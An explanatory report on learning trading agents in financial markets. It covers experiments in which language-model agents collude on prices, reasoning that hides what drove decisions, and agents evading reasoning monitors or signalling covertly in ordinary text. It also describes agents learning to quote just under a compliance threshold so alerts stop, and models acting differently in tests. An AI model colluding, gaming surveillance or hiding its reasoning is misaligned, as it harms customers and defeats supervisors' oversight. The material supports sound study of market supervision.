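They also acknowledge that constant experimenting would correct the agents' estimates, but reject it as unrealistic because of its cost. However, a real investor who had left a fund could still look up its performance and would notice that it usually paid out.

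### Language-model investors in the same fund

Anand and colleagues gave the same decision to 30 copies of a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, along with a written description of the fund. All the copies left the fund when θ was below 0.5, and all stayed when it was above about 0.77. Default risk made almost no difference, because the model calculated the average payoff and had no bad experiences to learn from.

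At intermediate values, some copies redeemed and others stayed, even though they had identical instructions and the researchers had set the model's randomness to its minimum. In their written reasoning, some copies expected the other investors to choose the outcome that was best for the group, and others prepared for the worst outcome. The theory allows both outcomes in this range, so neither belief is a mistake, but the total number of redemptions is hard to predict.

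When each investor received a private, slightly inaccurate reading of θ, these investors became more predictable, because each concluded that the others would redeem if their readings fell below some threshold. When the researchers removed all mention of a fund and described an abstract choice between two actions, fewer copies chose the equivalent of redeeming.

The language-model investors decided once and did not learn from results, so this half of the experiment contains no feedback loop. Comparing the two halves shows that the run in the other half came from how the agents learned and not only from the fund's rules. But the comparison covers only one language model and one simple learning method, and Anand and colleagues leave groups that mix the two kinds of agent for future work.

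### Similar agents that react alike

Many agents can sell at once without learning anything from one another. Suppose five trading programs each hold 500 shares and sell them all once the price has fallen 5 cents. An outsider sells 500 shares, which lowers the price by 5 cents. All five programs then sell, and their 2,500 shares lower it by another 25 cents. If four of the programs had instead waited for a fall of at least 12 cents, only the fifth would have sold, and the price would have fallen by 10 cents in total instead of 30.

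These programs affect one another through the price, but none of them changes its rule. Switching off learning before the sale would not have changed the result. In a learning loop the rules change, so the same outside sale could cause a small fall this month and a large one next month.

The two causes can combine. Agents that learn from the same price history may end up with similar rules, and then react alike when the price falls. Anand and colleagues cite Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), who argue that AI systems' speed and reliance on common data could make markets switch more abruptly between calm and crisis. Greater variety among the agents would help with the problem of similar rules, but it may not prevent feedback loops, which can form between agents of quite different design, such as the market maker and the taker studied by Foscari and colleagues.

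### August 2007 and May 2010

Two episodes show how much damage automated trading can do without any learning loop. In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds that picked shares by statistical rules suffered large losses at the same time, although the wider market moved little. In the best-known reconstruction, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of the kind these funds used. The strategy lost almost 7% in three days, then regained most of this on the fourth.

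Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell their holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, which then had to sell too. Khandani and Lo present this as a hypothesis because they could not see the funds' positions. The explanation requires similar portfolios and borrowed money, and it would apply equally if people made every decision to sell.

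On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what became known as the flash crash. A joint inquiry by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, found that a large investor had started an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

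High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The reselling raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, such a program raises its sales from 900 a minute to 2,700, even if no new investor wants to buy.

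This was a feedback loop between automated traders, but a fixed rule is enough to explain the selling program's part in it, and the inquiry's account does not require any program to have learned from the others. Neither episode is therefore evidence of learning agents. Both show that an investigator who finds programs reinforcing each other's trades still has to establish whether any of them changed its strategy.

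A later case raises the same difficulty about manipulation. In 2025, India's securities regulator temporarily barred the trading firm Jane Street from the country's markets over alleged index manipulation, which the firm denies. Anand and colleagues mention the case as a sign of how large algorithmic strategies have become. The case doesn't show that learning agents found or coordinated on a manipulative strategy, because the allegation concerns one firm's trading and a firm can choose such a strategy deliberately.

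### Central banks' concerns about herding

Central banks mostly worry about similar agents reacting alike. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warns that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same triggers. She told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could make sell-offs worse (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Bank is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, a simulated market for agents built on language models, to find out which features of the agents' design lead to herding.

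So far, the concern is about the future. Breeden says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. In April 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that the financial system had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, according to CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*. The commentary, written by a hydrologist with no trading experience, argues that the committee is watching the wrong group, because amateurs can now build trading agents on the same few language models as everyone else. His platform shows that such agents are easy to build, but not that they trade enough to move a major market.

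By contrast, an experiment at the Federal Reserve found that language models herded less than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory experiment on herding with language models in place of people. Each trader had some private information and could also see how the market had moved. The models relied more on their private information than people had. They could still be led to herd when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit and following others was the profitable choice.

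This result answers the central banks less fully than it appears to. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, herding means setting aside one's own information to copy others. The five programs in the example above sell together without copying anyone, because they apply the same rule to the same price. Agents that rely on their own analysis could also sell together if they analyse the same data in the same way. The experiment is designed so that private information differs between traders, but it may differ much less between copies of one model reading the same news.

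Other experiments with language models do find crowd-like behaviour. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), simulated traders chased rising prices and produced bubbles. During those bubbles, their written reasoning shifted from what the asset was worth to where the price was heading. Instructions that warned the traders about this habit made the bubbles much smaller. The paper leaves open whether such habits would fade or become stronger once the agents also learned from one another.

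## Trading agents built on language models

A language model produces text in response to a written prompt. To turn one into a trading agent, a firm needs only a program that describes the market in a prompt, sends it to the model and converts the answer into an order. The Q-learning agents in earlier sections started with no knowledge and needed millions of rounds of practice. A language model starts with some knowledge of how markets work because it has been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including textbooks on competition, as Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*.

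### History, notes and further training

The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while the agent is in use, and each call to the model starts without any information from earlier calls. Anything the agent learns from the market therefore has to be included in the prompt.

The simplest way to show an agent past rounds is to put a table of recent results in its prompt. Suppose two agents each receive a table of the last 20 rounds, and the first cuts its price in round 50. The second agent sees the cut in its prompt for round 51 and cuts its own price, which then appears in the first agent's prompt for round 52. This creates a short-lived feedback loop. By round 71, the row for round 50 has dropped out of the table, and nothing else about either agent has changed.

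Many agents also write notes to themselves, which the program copies into the next prompt. A note that rivals match every price cut can outlast the table and affect prices for as long as the agent keeps rewriting it. If the firm restarts the agent with a blank table and no notes, it loses everything it had learned about its rivals.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which pairs of agents built on GPT-6-Luna set prices for 30 rounds in five markets. In three markets, they settled into a range around the monopoly price. The researchers then continued each of those three markets for ten more rounds in three different ways, or 30 rounds in total for each way. When they kept both agents, prices stayed in the range in all 30 rounds. When they replaced one agent with a fresh copy, prices were in the range in 9 of 30 rounds, and when they replaced both, in 1 of 30. The fresh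 agents opened even higher, near the price ceiling in their prompt, so replacing agents didn't bring back competition.

Further training changes a model's weights. The developer's general training creates no feedback loop between a trading agent and the rivals it later meets, unless records of their trading end up in the training data. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ruled out this possibility by keeping their agents' queries out of the developers' training data. A firm that trains a model on its own trading results does create a feedback loop, which is as slow as in any other retrained system.

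In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) analyse this slow loop in a theoretical market where two sellers use the same model, and each retraining changes the model's tendency towards high prices. If the model's answers follow that tendency only loosely, competition is the only long-run outcome. Above a critical level of consistency, the market can also settle into collusion. Firms usually want consistent answers, so their efforts to make a model more consistent could push a market past that level.

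### High prices within a few hundred rounds

Most experiments with language models concern sellers setting prices rather than traders on exchanges. Fish and colleagues used a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each sets a price every round. The competitive price is 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.93. The agents, built on GPT-4, saw the last 100 rounds and their own notes. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the rival being a program.

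Fish and colleagues ran this market 42 times, for 300 rounds each, in December 2023 and January 2024. Half the runs used a prompt that stressed profit, and the other half used one that mentioned that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts, but they were much higher under the profit prompt, where profits came close to the monopoly level. A later check with GPT-5.2 also produced prices above the competitive level.

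Keppo and colleagues put agents built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in the same market, with ten runs for each variation. Two patient agents, told to value future profits almost as much as present ones, settled at a price of 1.80 after about 195 rounds. The average price was 1.62 when one of the two cared only about the current round, and 1.58 when one could not see its rival's past prices. Pairing the model with a smaller version of itself made little difference to the price, which was 1.78.

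Prices never settled when the rival was a Q-learning program, which fits the earlier suggestion that mixing algorithms hinders coordination. However, when the Q-learner kept learning, the lower of the two final prices still averaged 1.58, so unstable prices are not necessarily competitive.

Keppo and colleagues also report that adding sellers breaks up the coordination, with prices 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level for two, three, four and five sellers. But they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers lower the competitive price, which is 1.33 for four sellers according to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Recalculating with the right benchmark for each market gives a different picture:

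| Sellers | Final price | Competitive price | Excess over competitive price | Share of the gap to the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 0.26 |

Coordination weakens with more than three sellers but does not disappear. The figure for five sellers is the lowest price in the last round, so most customers would probably pay more.

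### Models from different companies

Competing firms may well buy their models from different developers. Lee tested combinations of four inexpensive models in markets of four firms, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four firms used the same model, the market scored 0.79 with Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.24 with DeepSeek's model on the profit index from the first section. Firms that all used GPT-5 nano earned no more than they would have under competition, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away.

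Mixing the models did not reduce coordination on average. Markets that included Gemini, which opened at the highest price, were more collusive than single-model markets made up of the same models, while markets that included Claude were less collusive. Among the three models that coordinated, Gemini earned the least in mixed markets because the others priced slightly below it. Investigators therefore cannot assume that the firm leading prices upwards profits most.

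Prices also drifted above the monopoly price when Keppo and colleagues repeated part of their study with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents settled at 2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price. By the market's demand formula, the firms earn only about a seventh of the extra profit that a cartel could earn at its best price. When the prompt told the agents to avoid collusion, they priced at 1.04, barely above cost. An agent that understood its market well would probably not choose either price.

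That instruction may not work everywhere. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. A prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion there. Their market builds on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), the firms in Lin's experiment were language models with persistent memory, and they divided the products among themselves without communicating.

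### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Fish and colleagues found that their agents tended to lower prices after a rival lowered its price and raise them after a rival raised its price, as they would if they were punishing cuts and rewarding increases. But Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that a firm concerned only with current profit would also match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut in this market. They also reproduced the pattern with gpt-oss-20b agents that were told to consider only the current round and so had no reason to punish a rival.

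Tran and Yu therefore made an exact copy of a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compared the rival's next prices in the two versions. They counted a response as punishment only if it went beyond what a firm maximising its current profit would do and if the price cut was unprofitable.

Of nine pricing agents that worked from prompts alone, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. Most of the others seemed to anchor on particular numbers. Expressing all the money in units worth a tenth as much, which should not affect competition, changed how collusive the prices looked in six of seven tests. Those tests used the researchers' own prompt and covered six models, one of them both with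 and without reasoning.

Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning. What it learned depended on its training partner:

- Trained against copies of itself, it learned to charge cost plus a half, close to the competitive price, and ignored its rival.
- Trained against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high. Two such agents then charged each other's customers 2.00 and earned 1.50 times the competitive profit. Neither responded to a 10% cut, so cutting would have paid.
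- Trained against a rival that often undercut it, it learned to match cuts. Two such agents also charged 2.00 and earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, but each matched a 10% cut in full, and the cut lost money.

The last two pairs can't be told apart by their prices and profits, although only one would resist a price cut. The matching agents had learned to handle a troublesome rival, and they enforced high prices when paired with copies of themselves. Two firms could produce the same result by buying the same model and training it separately against discounters.

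The effect was fragile, however. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. A costly price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting for ten rounds, but the agent never learned to start one. In each training run, the agent responded to undercutting about 40,000 times, but only 5 to 23 of those responses set a price low enough to count as a price war. Q-learners that tried every price found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience.

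### What is known about securities trading

Tran and Yu's paper also contains the most relevant experiment on trading. It uses Kyle's model, in which informed traders' orders are hidden among those of noise traders. Tran and Yu knew of no earlier work that had put language models in that market. Each trader receives the asset's value, a record of the last 30 periods and its own notes, then chooses an order. As in Dou and colleagues' market, a cartel of two would earn one-eighth more than two competing traders.

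In this market, traders should double their orders if noise trading doubles, because the market maker then moves the price half as much for each unit. Suppose two traders instead always order 0.6 units for every unit of value:

| Amount of noise | Competitive order | Cartel order | Index for an order of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | −2.8 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 2.3 |

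The index here compares order sizes instead of profits. The same trading habit looks very competitive when the market has little noise and more than fully collusive when it has a lot. Qwen3-8B behaved much like this, scoring −5.1 with low noise and 1.4 with high noise. GPT-5.5 stayed close to the competitive order size in both cases.

Tran and Yu found no sign of punishment among prompted traders, even when each could see the other's orders, and these traders earned no more than competitive traders would. Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself, learned to order exactly the asset's value. In one noisy market this earned 15% more than competitive trading would, but the rival did not respond to a forced change, and the agent traded the same way when it was alone. The extra profit therefore came from a fixed strategy that happened to suit the market.

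The same experiments give some independent support to the earlier results on Q-learning. In a noisy market, Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders also restrained their trading without punishing a rival that departed from this restraint. The effect disappeared when the agents updated their estimates for orders they had not placed. With little noise, the rival did respond to a departure, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

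These results are weak evidence about real exchanges because the simulated market has no order book and the traders do not carry holdings from one period to the next. The market maker's pricing rule was also fixed in the main runs, so a cartel would have profited at the market maker's expense rather than the noise traders'. The experiments on bubbles and herding in the previous section also used language models, but they did not test whether traders punish one another.

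Agrawal and colleagues (2025) reported that language-model sellers coordinated in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices, as on an exchange. But *Sticky Collusion*, which ran a pilot in that market, points out that each participant trades only one lot an hour, so no seller gains by undercutting. High prices could therefore persist there without coordination.

In most of the pricing games, every firm also sees exactly what each rival charged in the last round, which is information that traders rarely have. Keppo and colleagues found that hiding this information from one of two agents removed about two-thirds of the price increase. On an exchange, neither agent would normally know who had placed which order.

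Agents built on language models are also slower. A 1,000-round run took Keppo and colleagues two to three days, or about three to four minutes a round. An agent that slow could decide how to split a large order over a day, but it couldn't compete as a high-frequency market maker.

### Reading what the agents write

Unlike a Q-table, a language-model agent gives supervisors reasoning written in ordinary language before each decision. If an agent wrote that it was keeping its price high to avoid a price war, a compliance officer could investigate. But the text may not reflect what determined the decision. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that used hints planted in their prompts acknowledged doing so less than 20% of the time.

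Lee and Park asked whether accurate reasoning would reveal collusion. They ran nine models in two-firm markets and eight of those models in three-firm markets, with 300 rounds per run, and compared the agents' reasoning with their prices in two ways. They first checked whether the influences an agent described, such as a rival's price, matched the statistical links in its behaviour. They then checked whether an agent that wrote about cooperating or competing priced accordingly.

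With two firms, GPT-5 reasoned most accurately on the first check, scoring 0.94 out of 1, but still scored 0.56 on the profit index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model, with a profit index of 0.98. It scored second-lowest on the first check but highest on the second, because it wrote about cooperating and then set cooperative prices. With three firms, both models still earned more than they would have under competition.

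Lee and Park conclude that a regulator who used inaccurate reasoning as a warning sign would overlook GPT-5. They add that Claude's reasoning revealed the coordination, but that nothing would have prompted a regulator to read it. This second point is less convincing, since a low score on the first check is an anomaly that might attract attention. The score may also be misleading, because if two firms hold their prices nearly constant, statistics can't show how either would respond to a change, even if both describe their intentions truthfully.

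These results show that the accuracy of the agents' reasoning is a poor guide to whether they collude. They don't support the stronger claim in the paper's subtitle, that monitoring the reasoning "cannot detect" collusion. Someone who read Claude's reasoning would have learned a good deal.

Even accurate explanations may not reveal a pattern between agents. Suppose two agents each write, truthfully, that they are holding their price at 2.00 because earlier cuts reduced their profit. Each explanation covers one firm's decision and sounds like normal business judgement. The price stays high because each agent would match the other's cut, but neither has to write this down while nobody is cutting. A reviewer who saw only one firm's text could find it accurate and still miss the arrangement.

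Fish and colleagues provide the best evidence that the text agents write is worth reading. They replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and reran the next round, about 3,000 times in all. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, a reliable increase but a small one next to the monopoly margin of 0.93. The agents' notes therefore influenced their prices. However, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans (about one in 370) mentioned price wars, so a keyword search would have found little.

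Such a search would also raise false alarms. In Tran and Yu's experiments, some open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and was the only model that retaliated. Keppo and colleagues quote similar remarks from agents in the five-seller market, where coordination was weakest.

Messages between agents can be more revealing than private reasoning. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send each other one message per period, 79% to 84% of the messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and the traders did not punish each other for deviating. A compliance officer would still want to see those messages, because antitrust authorities look for communication, whether or not the plan works. This monitoring depends on agents communicating openly, but Reid, O'Callaghan and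 colleagues warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that agents could also coordinate through signals hidden in ordinary-looking text.

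## What human supervisors can and cannot see

A firm can read what its own language-model agent wrote before a trade, but not what a rival's agent wrote. Other records are also split among firms, venues and regulators. Together, these records may contain everything needed to reconstruct a feedback loop, but no single party normally has all of them.

### Three partial views

A firm has the closest view of its own agent. It has the code, sets the reward, and can log what the agent observed, what it did and how its estimates changed. It can also experiment on a copy of the agent. But it doesn't know its rivals' code, rewards or retraining dates, and in an anonymous order book it usually can't tell which rival posted a quote.

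The firm may also have little reason to look. If both share traders from the first section cut their usual orders from 400 shares to 300, each trader's position shrinks and its profit rises from $16 to $18. A risk manager would see both changes as improvements.

The venue records every order, change and cancellation on its own book and knows which member firm sent it. It can see that one market maker widened its quote shortly after another did. It can't see the agents' rewards, or the orders those firms place elsewhere. A market maker that loses money on one venue may be making it back on another, so the venue can't reliably calculate even the market maker's profit.

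The regulator can combine records from several venues, often with identities attached, and can demand code and logs from the firms it oversees. But it doesn't routinely hold those logs, so it first has to know which firms to ask and about which days. It may also oversee only some of the markets involved. In the United States, the SEC oversees shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees stock-index futures, and the flash crash of 2010 involved both.

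Suppose market makers A and B both quote a 3-cent spread, and A tries 2 cents for a while. B loses customers, and its agent learns to match the cut. A's agent then learns that cutting doesn't pay, and both go back to 3 cents. Each supervisor sees only some of these steps:

| Step | Firm A | Firm B | Venue | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrows its quote | Yes | Sees a better price, perhaps not whose | Yes | Yes |
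| B loses customers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B's agent revises its estimates | No | Yes | No | On request |
| B narrows its quote | Sees a better price, perhaps not whose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A's agent revises its estimates | Yes | No | No | On request |
| Both widen their quotes | Sees its own and the best price | Sees its own and the best price | Yes | Yes |

The two revisions make this a learning loop. Without them, the records show only that two firms matched a price cut and later raised their prices, which firms with fixed rules might also do. Only the regulator could compare the two revisions, and only if both firms had kept them. An agent that updates after each trade overwrites its old estimates unless somebody saves them.

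Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from systems in which several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. In a shared system, no organisation can control the whole, and failures can arise between agents that no single organisation's controls cover. They write about agents built on language models and don't claim that their framework extends to narrower learning programs, but an exchange fits their description of a shared system whichever kind of agent trades on it.

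More data would largely remove this obstacle, but firms would have to give their logs to the regulator, or to someone else with a duty to keep them secret, rather than to each other. Competitors who exchange details of their pricing strategies risk breaking competition law. Sharing logs might also make coordination easier, since Keppo and colleagues' agents kept prices much higher when each could see what the other had charged.

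### Wide spreads with innocent causes

A supervisor who had all these records would still have to interpret them. Suppose some customers know that a share is worth 10 cents more or less than the midpoint, and a market maker can't tell them from the others. It earns half the spread from each uninformed customer and loses 10 cents minus half the spread to each informed one. It breaks even when

half the spread = 10 cents × the informed share of customers

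The break-even spread is 2 cents if 10% of customers are informed and 3 cents if 15% are. A spread that widens from 2 cents to 3 could therefore mean that the market makers have stopped competing or that their customers have become better informed.

More data can help here. Prices move in the direction of a customer's trade by an average of 1 cent in the first case and 1.5 cents in the second. If individual price changes have a standard deviation of 20 cents, it takes about 6,400 trades to distinguish the half-cent difference clearly from chance. A heavily traded share can produce that many in a day, but a thinly traded contract may take months, and conditions may change in the meantime. Coordination through punishment is also most plausible in thin markets with two or three dominant firms, where supervisors have the least data.

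Supervisors who prove that a spread exceeds the break-even level still may not know why. Two market makers with no influence on each other's learning may charge more than their costs because there are only two of them. Agents may also have learned to quote wide spreads from unlucky trades, or each may be keeping its spread wide because the other would respond to a narrower one. As long as no agent departs from its usual quotes, these cases can produce identical records, like the two pairs of agents in Tran and Yu's experiment that both charged 2.00. Another year of records from the same undisturbed market would not show which cause was at work.

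The cause of a sudden price move can also be ambiguous. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, notes that hedge funds use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in many government bond markets. The Bank's market intelligence suggested that these funds had contributed to a rise in French bond yields by cutting their positions. An investigator who found trading programs selling together in such an episode would have to rule out this ordinary explanation before blaming what the programs had learned.

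### Speed and volume

The FCA's billion rows of data a day are far more than people can read. If a filter wrongly flagged one row in a million, it would produce 1,000 false alerts a day. Spending ten minutes checking each one would occupy 21 people full time. At the same error rate, adding data produces more false alerts to check.

Software can do much of the reading. According to the National Law Review, the FCA is building a "market first responder" agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale-market transactions, which should free its staff for more complex cases. Whether this helps with learning loops depends on what the software checks. A filter that checks one order at a time will pass every order in the A and B example, because each quote is normal on its own.

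The UK's Competition and Markets Authority already has a tool that compares firms' bids for public-sector tenders and looks for patterns that may indicate a cartel. A similar tool for learning agents would need to compare how several firms' quotes respond to one another over weeks. The authority says such technology complements its legal and economic analysis and does not replace it. That seems right for trading too, because many innocent patterns look suspicious.

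An analyst looking for spreads that stay too wide for months can work from last month's records, even though trading agents may place orders in microseconds. The agents need many rounds to learn, and firms that retrain them weekly add further delay.

Supervisors have much less time to notice a problem when prices fall suddenly. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's 2013 order against Knight says that an internal system sent staff 97 emails referring to the error before the market opened, and that nobody acted on them. This was partly because the firm hadn't designed the emails as alerts. Still, the fault was within one firm and its own messages described it, which made it much easier to notice than an interaction with a rival's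 agent.

Agents can also learn from automated surveillance. Suppose a firm reduces its agent's reward whenever the compliance system flags a spread wider than 4 cents. The agent will tend to learn to quote just under 4 cents, whether or not that spread is competitive. The alerts stop, and the compliance officer may conclude that the problem has gone away.

### Laws that require agreement or intent

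A regulator that proved two agents had learned to keep spreads wide by responding to each other might still have no case. The main US law against cartels, section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour is not enough by itself, because firms that watch each other may independently come to act the same way. EU law requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", and leaves each firm free to adapt to what its rivals do. Agents that learned to match each other without contact between their firms would probably fall outside both laws.

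Rules on market manipulation vary more. US cases generally require proof of intent or at least recklessness, which a court would have to find in the people who built or ran the agent. Regulators can bring civil cases without proving intent under the EU and UK market abuse regulations, which may cover trades that give misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level. These rules might reach agents that start a bubble in order to sell to momentum traders. They are harder to apply to agents that merely trade less or quote wider spreads, since doing so gives no obviously false signal.

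Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, takes a bleaker view in American Banker's *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole*. He says that models built or trained in similar ways could manipulate a market without communication or explicit intent, leaving authorities with "nothing to subpoena, no data to track" and nobody to charge. There may be no incriminating messages, as he says, but a regulator can still demand the code, the reward settings, the training logs and the orders. Regulators can also hold people responsible for how they supervise an agent, even without proof of a cartel.

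Removing this obstacle requires a change in the law, or in how courts read it, because more data cannot make up for a missing offence. The FCA is not pressing for such a change. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that the agency's priority was to make full use of its existing powers, as Legal 500 reports. The FCA has also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Firms should then report agents that malfunction, but a firm whose agent is earning steady profits may see no failure to report.

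### Rules for trading algorithms

The European Union has the most detailed rules on algorithms themselves. They come from the 2014 financial markets law MiFID II and a 2017 regulation on trading firms, 2017/589. Before using or substantially updating an algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from the live market and check that it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must then release the algorithm within preset limits on, for example, the number of orders and the size of positions. It must also review its systems every year.

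These tests focus on one firm's system, so a firm can pass them without ever running its agent against a rival's. An agent that keeps spreads wide but stable can also pass, because such spreads are not disorderly. The rules are hard to apply to continuous learning, because it is unclear when an agent that changes slightly after every trade has been substantially updated. Breeden also notes evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. A language model might be able to tell the two apart, though a simple Q-learning program cannot.

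During trading, the firm must monitor its algorithms in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and run automated surveillance for market manipulation. Venues must be able to identify which orders came from algorithms and which algorithm produced each one. These labels could greatly help an investigation by letting a regulator follow one agent's orders across several venues. But they don't show what an algorithm has learned, so two agents' strategies could change completely over a year while their labels stayed the same.

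EU regulators can also ask a firm for a description of its strategies, limits and tests. A description written when the agent started trading may be out of date after a month of learning, so a copy of the agent saved on a known date would be more useful. Anand and colleagues found that Q-learning and language-model investors produced very different outcomes in the same fund, which suggests a regulator should at least ask which learning method an agent uses.

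The UK kept broadly the same rules after leaving the EU. The FCA's multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls, published in August 2025, examined how firms that trade with their own money were meeting those rules. Such a review can show that a firm tests its programs badly or doesn't understand them, but it is less suited to finding an interaction between two firms whose controls both work.

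The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, is one of two rules that provide the main US controls. It requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. These limits cap how much an agent can trade, so they don't catch agents that have learned to trade too little. An agent that buys 300 shares instead of 400, for example, moves further inside its limits.

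The Consolidated Audit Trail is closer to what a supervisor would need. The SEC ordered it in 2012, after the flash crash had shown how hard it was to reconstruct trading across many venues. It records each order for US shares and listed options from when a broker receives or originates it, through any changes and transfers, to the trade or cancellation. Firms must report by the next morning, and a code links orders from the same customer at different brokers. In February 2025, the SEC exempted firms from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers, but regulators can still use the code to connect their orders.

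With this record, US regulators can study how one firm's quotes respond to another's on all the stock exchanges at once. They can't do the same when one of the firms also trades futures, because the record leaves futures out. The record is meant to show who did what and when. It doesn't contain the agents' rewards, estimates or training dates, so an investigator would have to infer or request everything about learning.

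None of these rules was designed to detect interaction between learning agents. The preamble to MiFID II mentions algorithms that overreact to market events and worsen volatility, so its drafters had one kind of interaction in mind. But a program can overreact without learning, and the controls that followed don't distinguish programs that learn from those that don't.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

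A circuit breaker pauses trading after a large price move. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, again for 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. Individual shares also have price bands. Most large companies' shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, and if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

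In the earlier bubble example, two speculators pushed a share worth $10.12 from $10.00 to $10.49. If this happened within a few minutes, the upper limit would be about $10.50, so the whole scheme could finish without a pause in trading. If it happened over an hour, the average would rise along with the price, and the limit would be even further away. A spread that is too wide doesn't trigger a circuit breaker.

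When a price moves far enough to trigger an automatic pause in trading, the pause can work even if nobody has diagnosed the cause. During the flash crash, an automatic mechanism stopped trading in stock-index futures for five seconds. The official inquiry found that selling pressure eased during the pause, and that futures prices stabilised and then recovered once trading resumed. But many individual shares kept falling for some minutes because they had no similar protection at the time.

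Learning agents may also adapt to the pauses. If being unable to sell during a pause is costly, an agent could learn to sell as soon as the price gets close to the limit, which would help trigger the pause. Economists call this the magnet effect, and human traders can cause it too, since they can reason the same way.

A kill switch stops one firm's trading. The EU's 2017 regulation requires firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, on any or all venues. At Knight Capital, stopping the program would have stopped the losses. A kill switch is a poor remedy for a learned pattern, because the agent keeps its estimates and will trade the same way when it restarts. Stopping one of two market makers also leaves customers with only one.

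In her speech, Breeden raises the possibility of safeguards that could slow or halt all trading if malfunctioning AI models caused a market collapse. The Bank of England has only listed these as ideas its simulations could explore, along with building public policy goals into agents' objectives. If a safeguard stopped only AI agents, other traders might be unable to provide the prices and offers that the market had come to expect from those agents.

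### What officials have said

Officials have made their warnings more specific without claiming that anyone has found a learning loop in a real market. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked whether greater use of AI could harm financial stability. According to Global Trading's report on the speech, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned of "deep trading agents" that human traders might not fully understand and that could collude without being detected. He added that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong.

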